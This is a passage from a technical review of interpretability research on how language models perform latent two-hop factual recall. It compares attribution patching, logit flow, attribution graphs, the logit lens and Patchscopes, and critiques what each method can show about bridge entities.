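EAP-IG with blended prompts performed best on average, though plain EAP did better on the hard science questions. More surprisingly, the approximations often outperformed real interventions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for real patching, which is slow. They also note that the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together. For instance, testing one signal at a time in the either-route model would select neither signal.

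The benchmark therefore tests whether high-scoring connections together reproduce the behaviour, not whether each score matches the effect of its own intervention. A circuit can also pass this test without the bridge entity. In the either-route model, the direct route alone keeps A at 1, so a circuit that leaves out B still has a perfect f.

The circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. None of them is two-hop recall. Some of the science questions may require combining facts, but the benchmark doesn't identify a bridge entity for these. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the later competition on the same circuit tasks. A separate part, on finding variables inside the network, also includes prompts such as "Paris is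 on the continent of", which require only one fact.

One team in the competition noticed that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores on some examples and negative scores on others, and filtered out those with unstable signs. On indirect object identification, the team's circuits matched the best baseline in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, but were slightly further from the full model in Gemma-2 (0.04, compared with 0.03). On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended prompts. In two-hop recall, a connection's sign might change because the model composes the facts on some questions and takes a shortcut on others. Zhao and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores, which ignores such differences.

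*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring every head with attribution patching, calculating a reliability score to flag suspect estimates, and correcting only the flagged ones by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. In the either-route model, whether this correction works depends on the formula for A. Under A = B + S(1 − B), the effect of the word "Imagine" at strength s is 2s − s². At s = 1 the slope is 0 but the curvature is −2, so a second-order estimate correctly predicts that removing the word lowers A by 1. Under A = min(1, 2s), the slope and the curvature are both 0 at s = 1, so the estimate misses the whole effect.

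The most direct check for two-hop recall would be to plot each component's attribution score against the measured effect of patching it on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues had both measurements for GPT-2 Large but used them to sort components into roles and did not report how well they agree. Their circuits included components whose measured effect was below 1%. EAP-IG may have overestimated the effects of these components, or patching one at a time may have had little effect because others supply the same information.

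## Logit attribution and attribution graphs

Gradient-based scores estimate how the answer would change if part of the network changed. Direct logit attribution instead divides up the logit that the network actually produced. The final vector is the sum of everything written to the residual stream at the last position, so the answer's logit is also a sum:

z = (u · e + Σ_l u · a_l + Σ_l u · f_l) / σ.

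Here e is the embedding of the last token, and a_l and f_l are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer l. The direction that the network's final matrix assigns to the answer, such as "Yoko Ono", is u. Most models rescale the final vector before applying this matrix, so the analyst divides by the scaling factor σ from the original run.

An analyst can split these terms further, down to a single head or neuron. The calculation needs only one run, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. But each term measures only a component's direct contribution to the answer's logit.

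### Why a bridge entity can score zero

Suppose one attention head copies a John Lennon signal, B, to the last position, and another copies a "spouse" signal, R. Both signals are 1, and neither directly affects the logit of "Yoko Ono". A neuron in a later MLP activates only when both signals are present, with activation m = max(0, B + R − 1), and adds 6m to that logit. Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of 6 and each head a score of 0, although removing either head would lower the logit by 6.

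An analyst can recover the heads' influence by tracing the neuron's contribution back to its inputs. The neuron receives 1 from B, 1 from R and −1 from a constant. Multiplying these by 6 gives each head a score of 6, which correctly estimates the effect of removing that head. But the two scores add up to 12, twice the actual logit, because the constant contributes −6. A score of 6 for the bridge signal therefore doesn't mean that the signal for John Lennon produced the answer alone.

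### Logit flow

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, trace contributions backwards with a method they call logit flow:

1. Split the updates to the last position into the outputs of MLP neurons and "attention neurons". An attention neuron is one dimension of what one head reads from one position.
2. Score each neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the predicted token s: log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h). Here v is the neuron's output and h is the vector entering its layer, and the network's final matrix converts both h and h + v directly into probabilities.
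3. Take the 300 attention neurons with the highest scores. For every earlier MLP neuron at every position, measure how strongly its output activates them, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
4. Add up the scores for each layer and position.

Step 3 can find a neuron that writes nothing in the answer's direction but activates another that does. But it goes back only one step, and it covers only the values that a head copies, so it doesn't measure a neuron's effect on where the head attends.

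The score in step 2 also depends on what the network has already computed. An output that adds 0.7 to the log-odds of the answer scores 0.69 if the answer's probability was 1%, but only 0.05 if it was 90%.

Yu and colleagues first applied logit flow to 889 single-fact questions in LLaMA 2 7B, such as "Mozart's mother is", which the model should complete with "Maria". They identified four stages:

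- Entity subject enrichment: MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him.
- Entity attribute extraction: attention neurons extract this information from that position.
- Relation subject enrichment: MLP neurons at "mother" and the last position develop it further.
- Relation attribute extraction: attention and MLP neurons combine it with the relation to produce "Maria".

The stages at "Mozart" match Geva and colleagues' account. The stages at "mother" and the last position add a step in which the network selects one of the facts it has recalled about him. To check this, Yu and colleagues compared the logits of Maria and Leopold, Mozart's father. At "Mozart" the difference was small in every layer, as expected, because the relation comes later in the prompt. At "mother" and the last position, it increased sharply from around layers 19 to 20.

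### When the model outputs the bridge entity

Yu and colleagues tested two-hop questions with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where Maria is the bridge entity and Leopold is the answer. In 568 questions where all the entities were people, they compared the answer with the bridge entity and with the person reached by skipping the first relation (Constanze, Mozart's own spouse). The answer ranked first in 52.3% of questions, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the other person in 5.3%.

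The "mother" position mattered less when the model answered correctly, contrary to what the researchers expected. Activation patching gave the same pattern. The table shows the importance each method assigned to the position of the first relation.

| Model | Logit flow: correct answer | Logit flow: bridge entity instead | Patching: correct answer | Patching: bridge entity instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
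| LLaMA 2 7B | – | – | 1.66% | 5.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38% | 32.18% | 4.98% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.50% | 40.36% | 11.23% | 21.52% |

Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the vector at "mother" is the same as in the single-fact prompt "Mozart's mother is", so its upper layers already promote "Maria". In LLaMA 2 7B, this information reaches the last position at about layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to find Maria's spouse. Those layers do raise the logit of "Leopold", but the information from "mother" raises the logit of "Maria" by more. This explanation partly agrees with Biran and colleagues' view that the second hop starts too late, but adds that the bridge entity competes with the answer.

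Comparing successes with failures is less informative than it looks, because logit flow traces whichever token the model predicts, which is "Leopold" in the successes and "Maria" in the failures. The "mother" position already promotes "Maria", so it would contribute more to the failures even if reading it did not cause them. A more direct test would block the last position from attending to "mother" in the upper layers in the failure cases. If "Leopold" then overtook "Maria", this would support the explanation.

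Yu and colleagues tested a remedy called back attention, which lets a lower layer attend to vectors from higher layers, then runs the network again. They trained it in five pretrained models, and accuracy on Biran and colleagues' questions rose from 3.9–11.5% to 34.6–47.8%. In the Mozart example, the mechanism had learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position, as expected from their explanation. However, they compared the trained models with models without this training, so some of the gain may come from the training itself. Their addition experiment has a better control, because they trained all the networks from scratch. A one-layer network scored 83.8% without back attention and 93.8% with it, compared with 92.5% for a two-layer network. This shows that reusing higher-layer information can replace a layer, but it doesn't show that a lack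 of layers causes the failures in two-hop recall.

### Query and value neurons

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) also look for neurons that contribute to the answer indirectly. They call the neurons that write the answer value neurons, and score them by the same increase in log probability as in logit flow. Query neurons activate value neurons. A query neuron's score is v · k, where v is the vector it writes and k is the vector of a value neuron's input weights. They propose that bridge entities act as query neurons.

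To test this in GPT-J, they removed the 100 highest-scoring query neurons from layer 16 or layer 18. Performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% and 61.9%, respectively. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while the rest of the network lost only 12.

This is good evidence that some neurons influence the answer by activating later ones, but weaker evidence that these neurons represent the bridge entity. Yang, Fan and colleagues selected the neurons for their effect on value neurons, and a neuron that carries the subject or the relation could score just as highly. When they projected query neurons into words, most of the words had nothing to do with the question. One neuron's top words included "LESS", "retaliate" and "Himself". A more direct test would measure whether the same neurons respond to different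 subjects that share a bridge entity.

ACE is a knowledge-editing method based on this account. It edits the MLPs in the layers with the most important value neurons, then the MLPs in the layers with the most important query neurons. The table gives average accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on an edited fact, such as which country Mark Trumbo's sport originated in after his sport is edited from basketball to football. ROME, MEMIT and PMET are earlier editing methods.

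| Method | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 38.6% | 18.7% |
| PMET | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 46.5% | 58.2% |
| ACE without the top three query layers | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| ACE without the top two value layers | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Yang, Fan and colleagues measured ACE's gains of 9.44 and 37.46 percentage points against PMET. Compared with the best earlier method for each model, the gains are about 8 and 29 points. But on GPT-J questions with one edited fact, ACE scored 45.3% and MEMIT 64.3%. ACE's advantage does not seem to come from editing more layers, because the earlier methods improved only slightly when they edited as many.

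The gains support the choice of layers more than the causal account. The test prompts include examples with written reasoning, so the edited model can write "football" before it answers. Accuracy could therefore improve because ACE installs single facts more reliably, without any change in latent two-hop reasoning. The query neurons in the removal experiment were also in layers 16 and 18 of GPT-J, but the paper's settings list layers 3 to 8 as the query layers that ACE edits. The settings also place value neurons in layers 28 to 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers. If those settings are right, the editing results provide little evidence about the neurons that the removal experiment identified.

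### How an attribution graph is built

A neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so a high score for it may not identify any particular entity. Attribution graphs try to avoid this problem by dividing the computation into features, which are units that researchers train to be easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for a single prompt as follows:

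1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLPs. A penalty on the number of active features means that only about a hundred are active at each position.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the prompt. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and fix the attention weights and scaling factors at their values from this run.
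4. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later feature and on the output.
5. Discard the features and connections that contribute little to the answer, then group similar features.

Fixing the attention weights and scaling factors makes the direct effects linear. If feature s has activation a_s and its connection to feature t has weight w_st, the edge from s to t has the value a_s × w_st. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active only if that input exceeds a threshold.

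Reading an edge as a share of the answer can be misleading because features have thresholds. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 0.7 and receives 0.6 from a Texas feature and 0.4 from a "capital" feature. The graph attributes 60% of its input to Texas and 40% to "capital". But removing either input takes the total below 0.7 and switches the feature off, so its entire output depends on each of them.

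With the error terms, the replacement model's output on that prompt matches the original exactly. Without them, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the model's most likely next token about half the time, on a test set that excluded prompts where the model was wrong or very confident. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an exact match on one prompt does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism, because they might react differently to a change.

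Error terms have no incoming edges, so if the transcoder fails to capture part of a bridge entity's representation, that part appears in the graph as an influence with no known source. Pruning could also remove a weak route through the bridge entity, because the default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by about 20%. A backup path that becomes active only after damage would be missing even before pruning, because the graph includes only features that are active in the original run.

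### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Dallas is the subject, Texas the bridge entity and Austin the answer. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Another route leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, so the graph includes both latent two-hop reasoning and a shortcut.

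Because a graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to test it by intervening on the original. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside the network, and the model output "Sacramento". *MicroLens* (2026) describes this result and reports the same outcome from a swap in Gemma-3-4B. If the answer had depended only on the direct route, it would still have been "Austin". The answer "Sacramento" rather than "Los Angeles" suggests that the model applied "capital" to the new state instead of just naming a well-known place in California.

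The swap shows that the bridge entity can determine the answer, but not how much of the original logit for "Austin" came through Texas. For example, the swap could change the answer in both of these hypothetical networks. In the first, Texas adds 4 to the logit of "Austin" and the direct route adds 2. In the second, Texas adds 2 and the direct route adds 3, but the experimenter inserts California at twice the normal strength.

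| Network | Austin before | Austin after | Sacramento after | Share of Austin's original score from Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bridge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Mostly direct | 5 | 3 | 4 | 40% |

Both networks switch to "Sacramento". To estimate the share, the experimenter would have to report both whether the answer changed and how far the "Austin" logit fell when Texas was absent.

### What fixed attention hides

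An attribution graph with fixed attention weights shows what information heads move between positions, but not why they attend to those positions. In a graph for completing an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found that the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend.

A bridge entity could act in the same way. Suppose a head at the last position gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, and each unit of weight adds 5 to the logit of "Austin". If a Texas signal already at the last position had raised that weight from 0.2 to 0.6, removing the signal would lower the head's contribution from 3 to 1. But the graph keeps the weight at 0.6, so it attributes those 2 logits to Dallas instead of Texas. Part of what looks like a direct route could therefore depend on the bridge entity.

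Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is x_q · W x_k, where x_q and x_k are the vectors at the receiving and source positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The largest terms show which pairs make the head attend to the source position. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, which they call head loading.

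In one example, the prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph contained a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but did not show why the model attended to it. With the new method, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the input to these heads' keys at "Sally", the model produced generic aunt names instead.

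Getting this effect required changing roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Also freezing the attention of the other heads cut that number by more than half, presumably because those heads could no longer compensate.

To keep the number of possible paths manageable, the extension uses features from every layer's residual stream instead of transcoder features, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. It explains attention scores but not the softmax normalization across positions, which also determines the attention weights. None of the published examples involves two-hop recall, so it is still unknown how much of the direct route from Dallas to Austin comes from attention that Texas influences.

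### Suppressing and amplifying the bridge entity

Most published analyses of attribution graphs cover only a few examples, partly because grouping the features by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated this step and tested their method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country other than the US. They built graphs for Gemma-2-2B and kept about 40 to 80 features in each. GPT-5 mini then described the features, based mainly on texts that activated them, and sorted the descriptions into groups.

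In 97 of the 100 graphs, one of the groups corresponded to the bridge entity. Two of the others contained features for the bridge entity, but the automated method had not grouped them. In the remaining one, the pruned graph had no such features. GPT-5 mini also saw the question and the model's top predictions, which may have made it more likely to notice the expected state or country.

Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups by intervention. Setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. Both effects occurred on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had answered incorrectly, so the model can answer incorrectly even when a bridge entity is influential.

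The result is hard to reconcile with the by-product and either-route models, in which removing or doubling B does not change A. The chain and shared models both predict the observed changes and differ only in how far the score falls when B is removed.

Measuring that fall accurately requires a group that contains all of the bridge signal and nothing else. The measured fall will be too small if some of the Texas signal remains in error terms or ungrouped features, and too large if the group also carries other information. One Texas feature in the Dallas graph responds to the names of Texan cities and counties as well as to the state itself. Suppressing it could weaken a general association between Texan cities, and so make "Austin" less likely even if the model had not looked up the capital. Suppressing groups for neighbouring states would at least show how much of the change comes from disturbing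 features of this kind. Doubling a group is less informative about the share, because it tests how the network responds to a stronger signal than it normally produces.

Whether a bridge entity appears in a graph also depends on the units the researchers choose. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model's own MLP neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the feature graph had a group for Vermont but the neuron graph did not. Both graphs describe the same model answering the same question, so a missing group is only weak evidence that the model did not use the bridge entity.

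*ADAG* (2026), which groups neurons automatically, reports intervention results for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. "Austin" kept a probability of about 94% to 97% after interventions on groups with little influence. Intervening on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced it to 52.7%, and the next most likely tokens were "Oklahoma" (22.1%) and "Atlanta" (11.8%). Both could begin the name of another state's capital, so the intervention seems to have partly removed the state but not the relation. Intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" had the opposite effect, making "Texas" the most likely output at 93.4%.

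This is strong evidence that the state and the relation contribute separately, but it does not show how much of the answer depends on Texas. If the original probability was about 96%, it fell by 45% in relative terms, but the log-odds fell from about 3.2 to 0.1, removing nearly all of the answer's lead. The group's label also mentions both Dallas and Texas, so the intervention may have weakened the direct route as well as the bridge entity. Separating them would require a group for each. An experimenter could then suppress the direct route first and measure the further fall from suppressing Texas.

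## Decoding an entity does not show that it is used

Knockout identifies a position, and attribution often identifies a component, but neither shows which entity the network represents there. To learn that, researchers decode the vectors at that point into words. This read-out can be good evidence that the vector at "Imagine" contains information about John Lennon, but it doesn't show what the network does with that information. The bridge signal B equals 1 in the intact run of all four small models, so a perfect read-out would find John Lennon in each of them, including the by-product model, where B has no influence on the answer.

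### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It treats an intermediate vector as if it were the network's final one:

1. Run the prompt and record the vector h at one position after one layer.
2. Apply the network's final normalisation, then multiply by the output matrix W_U, which turns a vector into one logit per token.
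3. Apply the softmax, and see how highly the token of interest ranks.

The logit lens computes p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)). This works only if the middle layers use roughly the same directions for words as the last layer. The post gives two reasons to expect this. Each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense.

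In one of the post's examples, GPT-2's prompt includes a sentence saying that people sometimes use the word "plasma" for a state of matter. The next sentence starts in nearly the same way and stops just before "plasma", which GPT-2 correctly predicts. At the last position, the lens ranks the word low until the final few layers. GPT-2 must have stored information about the word somewhere. This position may have held it in a form the lens cannot decode, or attention may have moved it there only in the final layers.

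The logit lens works worse on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens uses a separately trained linear map for each layer to convert that layer's vectors into approximations of the final ones. The map can correct for changes of direction between layers, but because it is trained to match the final vectors, it might also learn to predict an answer that the network has not computed yet.

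Both lenses score single tokens. Many names begin with "John", so a high score for that token is weak evidence for John Lennon in particular.

These read-outs are somewhat related to causal influence. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works, that is, where adding a concept's vector changes the model's output. But steering shows that the network responds to an added signal, and the network may not have used its own weaker version of that signal.

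### Patchscopes

Biran and colleagues looked for bridge entities with Patchscopes, which inserts a recorded vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method. The experimenter can choose the second prompt and the target layer, where the recorded vector replaces the placeholder's. The remaining layers then process this vector before the model generates text.

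The logit lens is the special case of Patchscopes in which the vector goes straight into the final layer, so the model does no further processing. With an earlier target layer, Patchscopes can decode vectors that the logit lens decodes as nonsense. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great.

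Patchscopes can still miss an entity that is present. Biran and colleagues found the answer at the last position in only 71% to 86% of the questions that the models answered correctly, although the information must have been there by the final layer for the models to output it. Biran and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations in decoding. The miss rate for bridge entities can't be measured in the same way, because the models never output them.

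The method can also find an entity that the vector does not contain. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion may add information. One of their suggested prompts is "The capital of X is". If an experimenter inserts a vector for France and the model writes "Paris", the vector may identify only the country, because the model can recall the capital during the decoding run.

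Suppose the vector at "Imagine" identifies the song at layer 5 but does not yet encode the performer. An experimenter inserts it into layer 5 of the decoding run, which leaves LLaMA 2 7B another 27 layers to recall the performer. The model generates text saying that Imagine is a song by John Lennon. If any mention of his name counts as a success, the experimenter will record the bridge entity as present at layer 5, although the model performed the first hop during the decoding run.

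### Knowledge supplied by the decoder

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether decoders add their own knowledge. A decoding model was trained on facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, then used to decode vectors from a model that had never seen those facts. A faithful decoder would have recovered none of them, but Patchscopes produced the fact the decoding model had learned in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the type of fact.

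Some of these hits were probably luck, because each type of fact had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had one attempt per target layer. Another method, which the researchers had trained for decoding, still scored between 12% and 45% with only one attempt. When Biran and colleagues decode a vector, the same model produces both the vector and the description. The decoding run can therefore use any fact that the original run could have used, so we cannot tell from its output which run recalled John Lennon.

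A decoder can also replace unusual information with a familiar association. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took vectors from sentences about items such as purple broccoli and inserted them into a question about whether the item was green or purple. The models often output "green". Accuracy was 18.84% lower on average for items with a strong usual colour than for items without one. The study's prompt offered the familiar answer as an option, so the effect might be smaller with the open-ended prompt that Biran and colleagues used.

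Their remedy suggests a control for two-hop questions. They run the decoding prompt a second time with the ordinary word in place of the placeholder, and subtract a multiple of the resulting logits from those of the patched run. For a question about "Imagine", an experimenter could write the song's title into the decoding prompt without inserting any vector. If the model mentions John Lennon as often as it did with the vector, the original result is poor evidence that the model had already identified him in the run that supplied the vector.

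### The argument from order

Biran and colleagues' account is one version of the sequential-circuit hypothesis. On this view, the network resolves the hops one after another in successive groups of layers, and each entity it finds is the input for finding the next. Liu and colleagues, who call this the hop-aligned circuits hypothesis, argue against it from cases where the answer appears before the bridge entity. The argument has four steps:

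1. A mediator must exist before the effect it helps to produce.
2. The first layer at which a read-out finds an entity is the layer at which the network computed it.
3. On some questions, the read-out finds the answer before it finds the bridge entity.
4. On those questions, therefore, the bridge entity did not mediate the answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that sequential circuits do not explain multi-hop recall in general, but their evidence still depends on read-outs giving the right order.

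A mediator must come before its effect, because a transformer layer cannot influence earlier layers, but the effect of interest is the final output, not the first trace of the answer. Suppose an early guess adds 1 to the logit of "Yoko Ono" at layer 4, and a route through John Lennon adds 5 at layer 20. A read-out might detect Yoko Ono at layer 4 and John Lennon at layer 6, even though the route through Lennon contributes five-sixths of the final logit. The order in which the two names appear shows only that the representation of Lennon did not cause the early guess.

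The assumption that a read-out shows when the computation happens is much weaker. The estimate can be too late because the network may represent an entity in a form the decoder cannot read, or use a signal too faint to decode. It can be too early if the decoding run computes the entity itself or produces its name by chance. These errors may also differ between a bridge entity at the subject's position and an answer at the last position, so they need not cancel out when the two estimates are compared.

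### Layer-order inversion

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE. They selected questions that the model answered correctly and whose separate facts it could also recall. They used the same Patchscopes setup as Biran and colleagues to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded.

Early layers can produce random text, which may happen to name a common country or city. Two filters check for this by comparing each generated text with the original question and removing the least similar ones. One discards the bottom 90% across the whole dataset, and the other discards the bottom 90% for each question. The table shows average layers without filtering and with the per-question filter.

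| Model and hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity at subject | Answer at last position | First bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |
| Llama 3, two | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3, three | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
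| Llama 3, four | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

The answer appears before the first bridge entity only for four-hop questions in Llama 3. It appears 1.37 layers earlier without filtering, 0.78 layers earlier with the per-question filter and 0.17 layers earlier with the dataset-wide filter. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appears about four layers after the first bridge entity without filtering, and filtering widens the gap. That result is based on only 42 questions, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

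Liu and colleagues also count cases where the answer appears before a later bridge entity. In the unfiltered three-hop data for Llama 3, for example, the answer appears at layer 4.64 and the second bridge entity at layer 7.41. With the per-question filter, they appear in the expected order, with the second bridge entity at layer 6.68 and the answer at layer 7.44.

They report no inversion on two-hop questions, and the averages support this, but the counts for individual questions in Llama 3 are less clear. Among questions where both entities were decodable, the answer became decodable first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. If the points at which the two entities first became decodable were random draws from the same distribution, each entity would come first about equally often, so a rate near 50% could be noise. The four-hop rate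 is clearly higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.0% to 77.4%. But both entities were decodable in only 116 of the 275 correct four-hop questions, so inversion occurred in about 81, or 29% of the 275.

### Chance hits and early dates

Taking the earliest successful layer makes the method prone to false hits. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so inserting a vector into each layer and generating three texts each time produces 96 texts. If each text independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the entity by accident, about 9% of vectors would produce a false hit.

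Common names would appear by accident more often, which could reverse the order in which the bridge entity and the answer seem to be computed. Suppose the network computes the bridge entity at layer 8 and the answer at layer 20, and the read-out always finds each entity from then on. At every earlier layer, the read-out has a 5% chance of finding the bridge entity by accident and a 15% chance of finding the answer. The first hit then comes at layer 6.7 on average for the bridge entity and 6.4 for the answer, although the network computed the bridge entity 12 layers before the answer.

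The unfiltered data show signs of such accidents. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became decodable at the subject's position at layer 2.63 on average, while the subject itself became decodable only at layer 5.34. With the per-question filter, the answer's average rose to layer 6.79. So the filters help, but they may not remove every lucky guess, because a question about a capital resembles any text about capitals, including text that names the right city by accident.

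To measure how often Patchscopes names the right answer by accident, researchers could count the cases where the text generated for one question names the answer to another question of the same type. They could also use knockout to stop information about the subject from reaching the last position in the first five layers, either directly or through words in between. The last position then cannot have derived the answer from the subject by layer 5, so any answer that Patchscopes still finds there must come from the wording of the question or from the decoding run. If the answer disappears, the early read-out probably depended on the subject.

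### The recall-and-extract account

Liu and colleagues propose that a network recalls many associated facts at once and then selects among them. Geva and colleagues had already described how MLPs add facts at one position, which Liu and colleagues call vertical recall. The new element is horizontal recall, in which the words read so far can trigger recall of a later entity without the network first finding every bridge entity. In both accounts, attention in the upper layers then extracts the relevant information.

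They describe the model's prediction as a sum over possible paths:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop path) × Π P(next entity | current entity, relation) + P(direct path) × P(answer | direct path) + other paths.

Suppose, for example, that the hop path has a weight of 0.7 and the direct path 0.3, each hop succeeds with probability 0.7, and direct recall succeeds with probability 0.5. On a two-hop question, the hop path contributes 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 and the direct path 0.15, so the direct path supplies 30% of the total. On a four-hop question, the hop path's contribution falls to 0.17, and the direct path's share rises to 47%. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that direct recall matters more for longer chains and weaker models, though the example assumes that direct recall is equally reliable at any length.

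The formula also treats the paths as mutually exclusive, so it adds their probabilities. In a real network, both can contribute to the same logit in a single run, and either may be enough on its own, as in the either-route model.

To test whether the early signal at the last position affects the output, Liu and colleagues used an intervention with three runs:

1. In the clean run, they record the probability of the correct answer.
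2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's embedding and record the internal activations.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the clean run but replace one activation with its corrupted version.

The effect is how much the answer's probability falls from the clean run to the patched run. This is causal tracing in reverse. Liu and colleagues chose this method because it leaves the rest of the computation intact, so they can measure what one position contributes at one layer.

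In GPT-J, corrupting early activations at the last few positions had a larger effect than corrupting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few positions had a much smaller effect than corrupting the subject.

The evidence for early recall and the evidence that it matters therefore come from different models. In Llama 3, the answer appears before the first bridge entity on four-hop questions, but corrupting the early signal has relatively little effect. GPT-J depends more on the early signal, but the answer appears after the first bridge entity. The intervention also replaces everything a position has received from the subject, so a large effect in GPT-J could come from losing the subject's name, or only the kind of thing it is, rather than the answer. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation as driven by a hypothesis.

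Their view that knockout works by weakening this early recall could explain a fall in probability from blocking the early layers. It fits less well with the finding that blocking the subject had its largest effect in the middle-to-upper layers, on both single facts and two-hop questions. Extraction in those layers explains this finding more easily, whether attention extracts John Lennon or a direct association with Yoko Ono.

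### What a sequential circuit can explain

Supporters of sequential circuits can reply first that each entity's average includes only the questions where the read-out found that entity. Suppose the read-out finds the bridge entity at layer 3 and the answer at layer 4 in 100 questions. In another 100, it finds the bridge entity at layer 8 and never finds the answer. The average layer is then 5.5 for the bridge entity and 4 for the answer, so the order appears reversed even though the answer did not come first in any question. Counts for individual questions avoid this problem, but they leave out 159 of the 275 four-hop questions in Llama 3.

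A more important reply is that a sequential circuit can operate alongside a direct route. Biran and colleagues say that other pathways most likely exist. A direct route may produce an early trace of the answer, while a slower route through the bridge entities supplies most of the final score. Liu and colleagues' own data are compatible with this, because the answer becomes much easier to decode at the last position in the deeper layers. The small effect of corrupting the early signal in Llama 3 also fits.

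This defence works only for the limited hypothesis that the network sometimes resolves the hops in order and uses the results, not for the stronger claim that it always does so. It also provides no positive evidence that the bridge entities contribute, since a direct route could also raise the answer's score in the deeper layers.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) provides better evidence for direct routes. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a two-step task and then a new case, and analysed questions where the model could perform both the individual steps and the whole task. When the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English antonym before the Spanish answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens did not show the director at all, even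 when the model answered correctly.

Across all tasks, 82% of examples had either a very weak or a strong signal for the intermediate result, which suggests that the model uses different methods for different questions. The signal tended to be weaker on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding closely approximated the answer's output vector, as one might expect if the model can map the input directly to the answer.

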